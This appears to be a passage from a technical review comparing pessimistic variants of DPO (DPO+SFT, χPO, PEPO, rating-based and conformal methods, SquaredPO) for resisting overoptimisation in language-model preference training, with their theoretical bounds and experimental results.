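Najafi and Fyshe present MMPO as a form of preference optimisation and attribute its unusual stability under changes in β to how they normalise the scores. A simpler explanation is that β appears only in the constants of the published loss, so it cannot affect the gradient. If their experiments used this loss, they compared DPO with plain imitation of the chosen responses.

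They trained four instruction-tuned models for five epochs on about 73,500 pairs, most of them from UltraFeedback, with three values of β. Two judge models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then compared each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 questions with those of the model it started from. The table gives the highest length-controlled win rate that each method reached at any epoch and any β.

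| Model | Imitation of chosen responses (MMPO) | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 68.1% | 16.3% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 67.5% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 67.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 63.4% | 64.5% |

Imitation alone beat the starting model about two times out of three. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it came within about one point of the best DPO run, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. However, imitation reduced general ability more than DPO did. At these peaks, the imitating model averaged 54.8% on ten language-understanding tests and the DPO model averaged 57.4%.

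The DPO results for the smallest model are so poor that DPO's settings were probably unsuitable. Najafi and Fyshe chose settings by the share of held-out pairs that each method ranked correctly, which had little or no correlation with DPO's win rate in the Pythia experiments. The table therefore doesn't show that imitation is better than well-tuned DPO, but it does show that imitation can account for much larger gains than Liu and colleagues found from adding an SFT term, on largely the same kind of data.

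One of the ablations supports this reading. Najafi and Fyshe removed log σ(a − b) from the loss for the 360-million-parameter model, which leaves −log(e^a + e^b). The log-probabilities of whole responses usually differ by much more than the constants, which the code scales to lie between 0 and about 1. The remaining loss therefore mostly trains the model to imitate whichever response it already assigns the higher probability, largely regardless of which one won. The win rate still rose slightly. A small model seems to gain a lot from imitating any UltraFeedback response, because even the rejected ones often come from stronger models.

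*Rethinking DPO* provides a partial control because it also reports its 0.5-billion-parameter model's scores after the SFT stage. On IFEval, the base model scored 17.07, SFT on the chosen responses raised this to 23.03, and DPO or DPO+SFT added another 2 to 3 points. The SFT stage thus produced about two thirds of the total gain. A full control would have continued the SFT stage for as many steps as the preference training.

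The source of the responses probably explains why imitation helps so much in these studies and less in that of Pang and colleagues. With UltraFeedback, a small model learns from responses written by larger ones. Pang and colleagues mostly trained a model on its own successful solutions, which contain less that is new to it, so there was more to gain from contrasting them with its failures. Their study is therefore the best evidence that combining the two losses achieves something neither loss can achieve alone. This has not been shown for chat data, which Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments.

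### Decline under longer training

Cen and colleagues came closest to testing for overoptimisation, because they tracked accuracy during training. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each of the 1,119 training questions gave three pairs in which the correct answer was preferred to an incorrect one, for a total of 3,357 pairs. The models were Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Flan-T5-XL, an older model from Google. They trained each model for 3,000 steps with DPO, IPO and DPO+SFT, tuned all the methods on validation data, and measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps.

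DPO's accuracy declined as training continued, while that of DPO+SFT held steady. The pessimistic account predicts this pattern, which appeared after each method had been tuned. Cen and colleagues present the results only as curves. The accuracy scale spans about 30 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only about 6 points for the larger Llama model and 4 for Flan-T5-XL. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the differences for the last two models are at most a few standard errors.

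This decline may also be ordinary overfitting, unlike the one in the Pythia experiments, which occurred within a single epoch. Even with a batch of eight pairs, 3,000 steps would go through the dataset about seven times.

The task is also unusually favourable to imitation. The correct response is a single letter, and the SFT term trains the model to produce it. This is supervised classification, a natural method for multiple-choice questions even without preference data. Cen and colleagues report no run that used imitation alone.

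Imitation was probably a large part of the loss, too. They tried weights from 0.01 to 10 and chose 1. If their code averages both losses over a batch and keeps β at 0.1, that weight corresponds to η = 1. The SFT term would then push up the probability of the correct answer twice as strongly as the DPO term at the start of training, and about 21 times as strongly once the implicit reward margin reaches 3.

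The pessimistic theory is mainly concerned with coverage, which is hardly a problem among the answer options because the three pairs for each question include the correct letter and all the incorrect ones. Only text outside the options is uncovered. The SFT term stops DPO from lowering the probabilities of all the letters together, so its benefit may come from keeping the model in the required format rather than from correcting overestimated rewards.

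Najafi and Fyshe's five-epoch runs also show DPO's performance declining, although they do not include DPO+SFT. With β = 0.01, DPO's win rate over the starting model fell from 71.8% to 53.2% for the 360-million-parameter model and from about 45% to 12% for the 1-billion-parameter model. Imitation was steadier, with the smallest model's win rate rising from 47.7% after one epoch to 67.3% after five and the 360-million-parameter model's also rising.

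But imitation did not always prevent a decline. The 1-billion-parameter model reached 62–67% within two epochs and dropped to 51–54% by the fifth. Its loss only trained it to imitate the chosen responses, so overestimated rewards cannot have caused the drop. An SFT term may therefore slow the deterioration that DPO causes without protecting the model from overfitting, especially once the term dominates the gradient late in training.

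An experiment can separate the effect of pessimism from that of imitating good answers by using a baseline policy that is no better than the starting model. Cen and colleagues did this in two artificial problems where they knew the true reward. The first had ten responses with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The second had fifty responses to each prompt, and the reward was a linear function of ten features. The reference policy produced the data and also served as the baseline, so imitating it perfectly would only have reproduced the starting point.

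Across 50 runs of each problem, Cen and colleagues found that the pessimistic objective had a consistently smaller shortfall than maximum likelihood at the dataset sizes they tested. Learning from better examples cannot explain this gain, but it could come from staying closer to the reference policy, which a larger β would also achieve. They kept β at 1 in both problems, so they did not test whether a better choice of β would have given maximum likelihood the same advantage.

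## Other ways to make DPO pessimistic

A pessimistic method must distinguish rewards that the data support well from rewards that are high by chance. The SFT term does this implicitly, by lowering whichever inflated rewards the comparisons support least. Other methods use an explicit signal, such as distance from the reference policy or disagreement between several models.

### χPO: a penalty that grows with the coverage coefficient

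Huang and colleagues change one function in the DPO loss. Let z = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO's implicit reward is β log z. Their method, χPO, replaces it with

β(z + log z)

and cuts off the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards at ±2R_max, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The rest of the loss stays the same.

The new function comes from adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective, the χ² divergence:

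χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ E_π_ref[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)²] = (C − 1)/2.

Apart from constants, this penalty is the coverage coefficient C. As the discussion of all-policy concentrability showed, if the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from π_ref, the learner can misjudge a policy's average reward by up to √C · ε. A penalty of βC offsets that error however large C is, because

√C · ε − βC ≤ ε²/(4β).

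A KL penalty can't do this, since it may grow only with the logarithm of C. The earlier policy gives a useless response 69% of the time because the fitted reward for that response is wrong. The policy's reward is overestimated by 0.69, but its KL penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.57, whereas its χ² penalty would be about 236.

χPO keeps the KL penalty for a technical reason. The DPO derivation recovers the reward from the optimal policy, so different rewards must lead to different probabilities. With the χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give several responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards then leave no trace. Suppose two responses are equally likely under π_ref and have rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.1 the best policy under the χ² penalty always gives the first, and the formula for the reward then implies a difference of 0.2 instead of 1. The logarithm in the KL part falls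 without limit as a probability approaches zero, which keeps every probability positive and makes the formula exact. Huang and colleagues show that any KL weight between zero and the χ² weight gives the same guarantee, as long as it is above zero.

At the optimum, χPO can make a response more likely by a factor of order 1 + R_max/β, which is 11 for R_max = 1 and β = 0.1. The corresponding factor for DPO is about 22,000. χPO would raise the probability of the useless response above from 0.01% under π_ref to 0.09%. In the four-response counterexample to DPO+SFT, with the same wrong reward, χPO gives the worthless response 3% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO.

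The limit also applies when the reward is correct. If the rare response were excellent, χPO would need a β of about 0.00015 to produce it 69% of the time.

### The guarantee for χPO

The theorem assumes that π_ref produced both responses in every comparison and that verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy class Π must contain the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the combined penalty. Finally, for every policy in Π, the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt must differ by at most some V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors, the learned policy's shortfall against any target policy is at most

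V e^(2R_max) √(C ℓ/n) + βC + V² e^(4R_max) ℓ/(βn), with ℓ = log(|Π|/δ),

where C is the target's coverage coefficient, |Π| the number of policies in the class and n the number of comparisons. A large β increases the second term, which is the cost of excess caution, and a small β increases the third, which is the cost of overoptimisation.

The theorem doesn't require a convex class, so it covers cases where the guarantee for DPO+SFT fails. It also gives a better rate, √(C/n), but only if the developer sets β using the target's C. If the developer doesn't know C and sets β proportional to 1/√n, the bound scales as C/√n, much like the one for DPO+SFT. Huang and colleagues prove that, in one version of the setting, a single β achieves the better rate against all targets, but they know of no way to find it from data.

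This bound is no more informative numerically than the earlier one. If we take V = 2R_max and ignore constants, then for 60,000 comparisons, 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 0.19√C at R_max = 1 and about 2,800√C at R_max = 5.

The assumption about π_ref matters most in practice, because χPO measures uncertainty by how rarely π_ref gives a response, not by how few comparisons include it. In the example with responses A and B, A won 280 of its 400 comparisons with a third response, and B won 4 of 5. The table gives the probability of B at β = 0.1. In the first column, π_ref gives each response a third of the time. In the second, it gives each response as often as it occurs in the data, so it gives B 0.6% of the time.

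| Objective | Uniform π_ref | π_ref matches the data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.5% | 73% |
| DPO+SFT, baseline: third response, η = 0.005 | 30% | 13% |
| χPO | 94% | 4% |

χPO is the most cautious about B when π_ref matches the data. Otherwise, it treats B as if the data covered it well and follows B's four lucky wins almost as closely as DPO does. The SFT term works in both cases because it acts directly on the fit to the comparisons.

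The Bradley–Terry assumption also matters. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee if preferences can be arbitrary, for example cyclic. They construct two problems in which the data cover an ideal policy well, yet every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them, no matter how many comparisons it has.

### χPO in a summarisation experiment

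Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summarisation data with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline. The table shows win rates at the end of training, with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
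| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO is far more tolerant of a small β and of long training. DPO nearly always loses at β = 0.005, while χPO still wins about half its comparisons. In runs that Huang and colleagues measured every 250 steps, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined. χPO kept improving before it levelled off.

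It is less clear whether χPO produces a better model. The best results in the table, 56.5% and 55.8%, differ by much less than their standard errors. At the same β, χPO stays much closer to π_ref in KL divergence, so the table compares a strong penalty with a weak one. DPO might do as well with a larger β or earlier stopping. χPO still declines at β = 0.05, from 56.5% to 48.0% over four epochs.

The experiment has no DPO+SFT arm. It also doesn't meet the theorem's assumption that the reference policy wrote the summaries, because they date from 2020 and Pythia from 2023.

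### PEPO: agreement between policies trained on different data

Barla and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the comparisons instead of from π_ref. Their method, PEPO, splits the dataset into L disjoint parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. A preference based on a few wins that happened by chance will probably appear in only one part, so the policies will disagree about it. PEPO then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each response.

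Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%, and another gives them 60%, 5% and 35%. The lower probabilities for each response are 60%, 5% and 2%, which add up to 67%. Dividing by this sum gives 90%, 7% and 3%. The second and third responses, each favoured by only one policy, end up with low probabilities.

Summing the minima over all possible texts is infeasible, but rejection sampling doesn't need the sum. A developer draws a response from one policy, accepts it with probability equal to the response's minimum divided by its probability under that policy, and draws again if it is rejected. In the example, 67% of draws are accepted.

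The theory also multiplies each policy's probabilities by a correction factor before taking the minimum, so that all the policies measure reward on the same scale. In the example with A and B, suppose B won two of its three comparisons in one part and both of its two comparisons in the other. The second policy's reward for B would grow without limit, so suppose training stops when it reaches 3. With a uniform π_ref and β = 0.1, the first policy answers with A 82% of the time and the second almost never does. Without the correction, the combined policy therefore always answers with B. With it, the combined policy answers with A about 80% of the time.

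The correction for a prompt depends on recorded responses to that prompt, so a developer cannot compute it for a new prompt. In nearly all their large experiments, Barla and colleagues use a faster version that takes the minimum token by token and omits the correction.

#### The guarantee for PEPO

PEPO's bound on the shortfall is, ignoring logarithmic factors,

√(C e^(R_max) · X · K²/N),

where X is the number of prompts, K the number of possible responses and N the number of comparisons. C measures coverage against the distribution that really produced the data, and the developer need not know either. That is a real advantage over χPO. The result holds only for the tabular case, in which nothing learned from one prompt carries over to another.

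Each prompt in UltraFeedback has one comparison, so the ratio of prompts to comparisons, X/N, is 1 and the bound always exceeds the range of the rewards. The theorem also sets the number of policies at L = 3.5 · ln(XK²/δ), where K is the number of possible responses to each prompt. Even if only four responses to each of 60,000 prompts were possible, L would be 59 at δ = 0.05, while the experiments use two to four policies.

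The proof also has a gap. It requires every policy to imply a cautious win rate for each response in a pair. This rate is the response's wins divided by two more than the number of comparisons. If one response wins four of five comparisons, the two rates are 4/7 and 1/7. No policy can imply both, because the win rates it implies for the two responses must add up to 1.

#### Experiments and cost

Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and compared each trained model with its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. DPO's win rate rose in the first few epochs and then fell considerably, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once L was large enough. This held for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and PEPO also did well with Yi-34B. On two of the smaller models they included χPO and DPO+SFT, which makes this a rare direct comparison of pessimistic methods:

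| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

These win rates are from each method's best epoch, so they don't show how much any method declined. The standard errors reflect variation between questions, not between training runs, since all experiments used a single random seed.

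This comparison may understate how well DPO+SFT works. Barla and colleagues applied the SFT term to the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, whereas Liu and colleagues applied it only to the chosen ones when they trained chat models with DPO+SFT. Barla and colleagues also list only one SFT weight, 0.005, but tried several values of L for PEPO. The 15-point gap on Mistral is too large to be noise from the choice of questions, but a better baseline policy or SFT weight might have narrowed it.

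It is also unclear how much of PEPO's gain comes from pessimism, since combining several models often helps even when the combination is a plain average. In one test, Barla and colleagues replaced the minimum with the average probability minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In their theory the multiple is √(L − 1) for L policies, or about 1.4 for three, but 0.1 worked better. This nearly plain average had a higher win rate than the token-by-token minimum. Comparing it with the plain average would show whether the small deduction matters.

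Training PEPO takes little more compute than training DPO. Each policy adds a small set of parameters to a shared model, about 0.5–1.5% of that model's size, and is trained only on its own part of the data.

Generation takes more compute, since every policy has to compute a probability for each token. Producing and judging the AlpacaEval 2 answers with an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 took about 1.25 hours with the token-by-token version, around 4 hours with the version that uses the average, and about 80 hours with exact rejection sampling. Rejection sampling was so slow because the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training went on and the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts. PEPO also doesn't yield a single model that a developer could train further, so it suits only the last stage of training.

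### Reward models and ratings

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, which supplied one of the derivations of the SFT term, also proposes to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. The policy then learns by distillation, meaning that its implicit reward margins should match a reward model's. For one reward model r̂ the loss on a pair is

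(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − [r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l)])².

Unlike the DPO loss, a loss that trains the policy to match a reward model's margin is lowest at a finite margin, so a single recorded win doesn't keep pushing the margin up. But the loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses, so both can lose probability together. The method is made pessimistic by using several reward models and preferring policies close to π_ref among those that match one of the models. Developers have to train the reward models first, which makes the method less simple than DPO. It also doesn't protect against errors that all the reward models share.

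Many datasets, including UltraFeedback, already contain ratings that can replace a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to use the gap between the two responses' ratings. RDPO subtracts a multiple of the gap from the implicit reward margin inside the sigmoid. ML-RDPO divides the distillation loss above by twice the assumed variance of the ratings' errors and adds the result to the DPO loss.

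Ratings reduce the noise in the fitted reward. When one response has a much higher reward than the other, verdicts give little information about the size of the gap, which is why the earlier guarantees worsen exponentially with R_max. A rating shows the gap directly. In Viano and colleagues' bound for ML-RDPO, accurate ratings reduce a factor of e^(R_max) · R_max² to R_max², which cuts the data requirement about 150-fold at R_max = 5.

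Neither method is pessimistic, however, and both bounds depend on all-policy concentrability. Viano and colleagues can instead require coverage of only the target policy by adding a χ² term and assuming that π_ref produced the data, but they found that the term can make training numerically unstable. Their analysis of ML-RDPO also assumes that the verdict and the rating are independent measurements of a pair. In UltraFeedback the ratings determine the verdict, so the verdict adds no information beyond them.

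Viano and colleagues tested RDPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with two benchmarks. It had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and came second or third in the others. The study included DPO and distillation from ratings alone, but its main comparison left out DPO+SFT. When the researchers swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the pairs, RDPO performed almost as well as before with a moderate weight on the ratings, but deteriorated quickly with a weight four times as large. The developer therefore has to judge how reliable the ratings are.

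### Calibrated uncertainty

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that derived DPO+SFT, measures uncertainty with conformal prediction. This technique checks how often a model's predictions fail on set-aside data. The developer first trains a pilot policy with DPO on part of the comparisons, then records how improbable each verdict in a second part was under that policy and sets a threshold that a share 1 − γ of the verdicts pass.

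For a new pair of responses, one or both verdicts may pass the threshold. If only "y beats y′" passes, the final policy's loss for a positive implicit reward margin u is

−log σ(u) + (γ/α)u,

where α is the tolerated chance that the true reward difference lies outside the range inferred for it. For γ = 0.05 and α = 0.3, the loss is lowest when y wins 83% of the time, so the margin stays finite. If both verdicts pass, the loss is lowest at u = 0. The final training stage needs prompts and pairs of responses, but no human verdicts.

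The calibration holds on average over pairs like those in the dataset, so the range may still be wrong for particular kinds of response, including the unusual ones that overoptimisation moves a policy towards. The performance bound reflects this limitation. Its coverage coefficient is a maximum over all policies in the class, so the bound isn't a single-policy guarantee.

The paper also proves a lower bound. In a constructed problem with d parameters, n unlabelled pairs and m calibration comparisons, the shortfall is at least a constant times

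d/n + (1 − 2γ/α)² · (γ + 1/m)

with a probability of at least 1/16, given a suitable pilot sample. The theorem covers values of γ below α/2. More unlabelled pairs shrink only the first term, and more calibration data shrinks only 1/m. With γ and α fixed, a bias of order (1 − 2γ/α)² · γ therefore remains however much data of either kind the developer collects. It comes from the ranges that the method infers for the reward differences.

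The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and rankings of six responses. At the same target coverage, LatentCP-DPO's sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller than DPO's. It ordered 66.6% of held-out pairs correctly, against 66.5% for DPO. Both results measure fit to held-out preferences, and that fit tracked answer quality poorly in the Pythia experiments. The main experiment set γ = 0.2 and α = 0.3. With pairwise verdicts, that ratio of γ to α would make a margin of zero optimal for every pair, and the policy would learn nothing.

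### SquaredPO: resisting displacement

Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, a loss that targets likelihood displacement. The function behind their 37% ceiling on recorded responses, t log t, is lowest at a ratio t below 1, so the penalty rewards a fall in the probability of those responses. SquaredPO removes this reward by replacing t log t with a function whose minimum isn't below 1. SquaredPO is the alternative loss that held up much better than DPO over their four epochs of training.

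SquaredPO does not estimate uncertainty. In the example with A and B, both responses are in the data, and the loss does not discount B's four wins. Like the SFT term, it guards against a drop in the probability of recorded responses, but it does not adjust poorly supported rewards.

### Collecting new comparisons

All these methods leave the dataset unchanged, so they can only avoid response B, not find out whether it is good. Suppose a developer collects 95 more comparisons of B and it wins 57 of them. B has now won 61 out of 100, and its fitted reward falls from 1.39 to 0.45, so A, at 0.85, is clearly better. If B had instead kept winning 80% of the time, the developer would have learned that B is better than A, while a pessimistic method would have avoided it.

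Collecting new data also helps with coverage. Without pessimism, a learner's shortfall depends on how well the data covers both the target policy and the learned policy. If the comparisons come from the current policy, the coverage coefficient for the learned policy is close to 1. The coefficient for the target policy can still be large, which is why Xie and colleagues needed an optimistic term to make their online method explore.

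Song and co-authors (2024) link DPO to all-policy concentrability and also prove that reinforcement learning with samples from the current policy needs the data to cover only policies within a certain KL distance of π_ref. Their hybrid method gets part of this benefit without new preference labels by fitting the recorded comparisons with the DPO loss and computing the KL penalty on fresh responses from the current policy. This restores the penalty that DPO loses on unrecorded responses, though a KL penalty is still weak against rare responses with inflated rewards.

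Having people judge responses in every round is expensive. An AI judge is cheaper, but the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors. A program that checks answers avoids both problems, as in the maths experiments of Pang and colleagues, but few tasks have answers that a program can check.

The table compares these options with the SFT term.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Main assumptions | Extra cost | Evidence |
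|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | Fit to the comparisons, relative to a baseline policy | Convex reward class; data cover the baseline | Almost none with chosen responses as baseline | Small gains on chat data, a large one on maths |
| χPO | Rarity under π_ref | π_ref produced the data | None | Tolerates a small β and long training; similar best score to DPO |
| PEPO | Disagreement between policies | Tabular case; gap in the proof | Several policies run for each token | Beat χPO and DPO+SFT on two models, one seed |
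| Distillation from several reward models | Disagreement between reward models | One of the models is nearly right | Training the reward models | No direct comparison with DPO+SFT here |
| LatentCP-DPO | Errors on set-aside comparisons | New pairs resemble old ones; all-policy coverage | Two training stages and calibration data | Slightly better fit to held-out rankings |
| RDPO and ML-RDPO | Assumed accuracy of ratings | All-policy coverage unless a χ² term is added | Ratings | Best or near best in six tests |
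| SquaredPO | None | Targets displacement, not uncertain rewards | None | Far less decline than DPO over four epochs |
| New comparisons | New verdicts replace the estimate | The learner explores; the judge is reliable | Generation and judging in every round | Consistent with gains from fresh data in earlier experiments |
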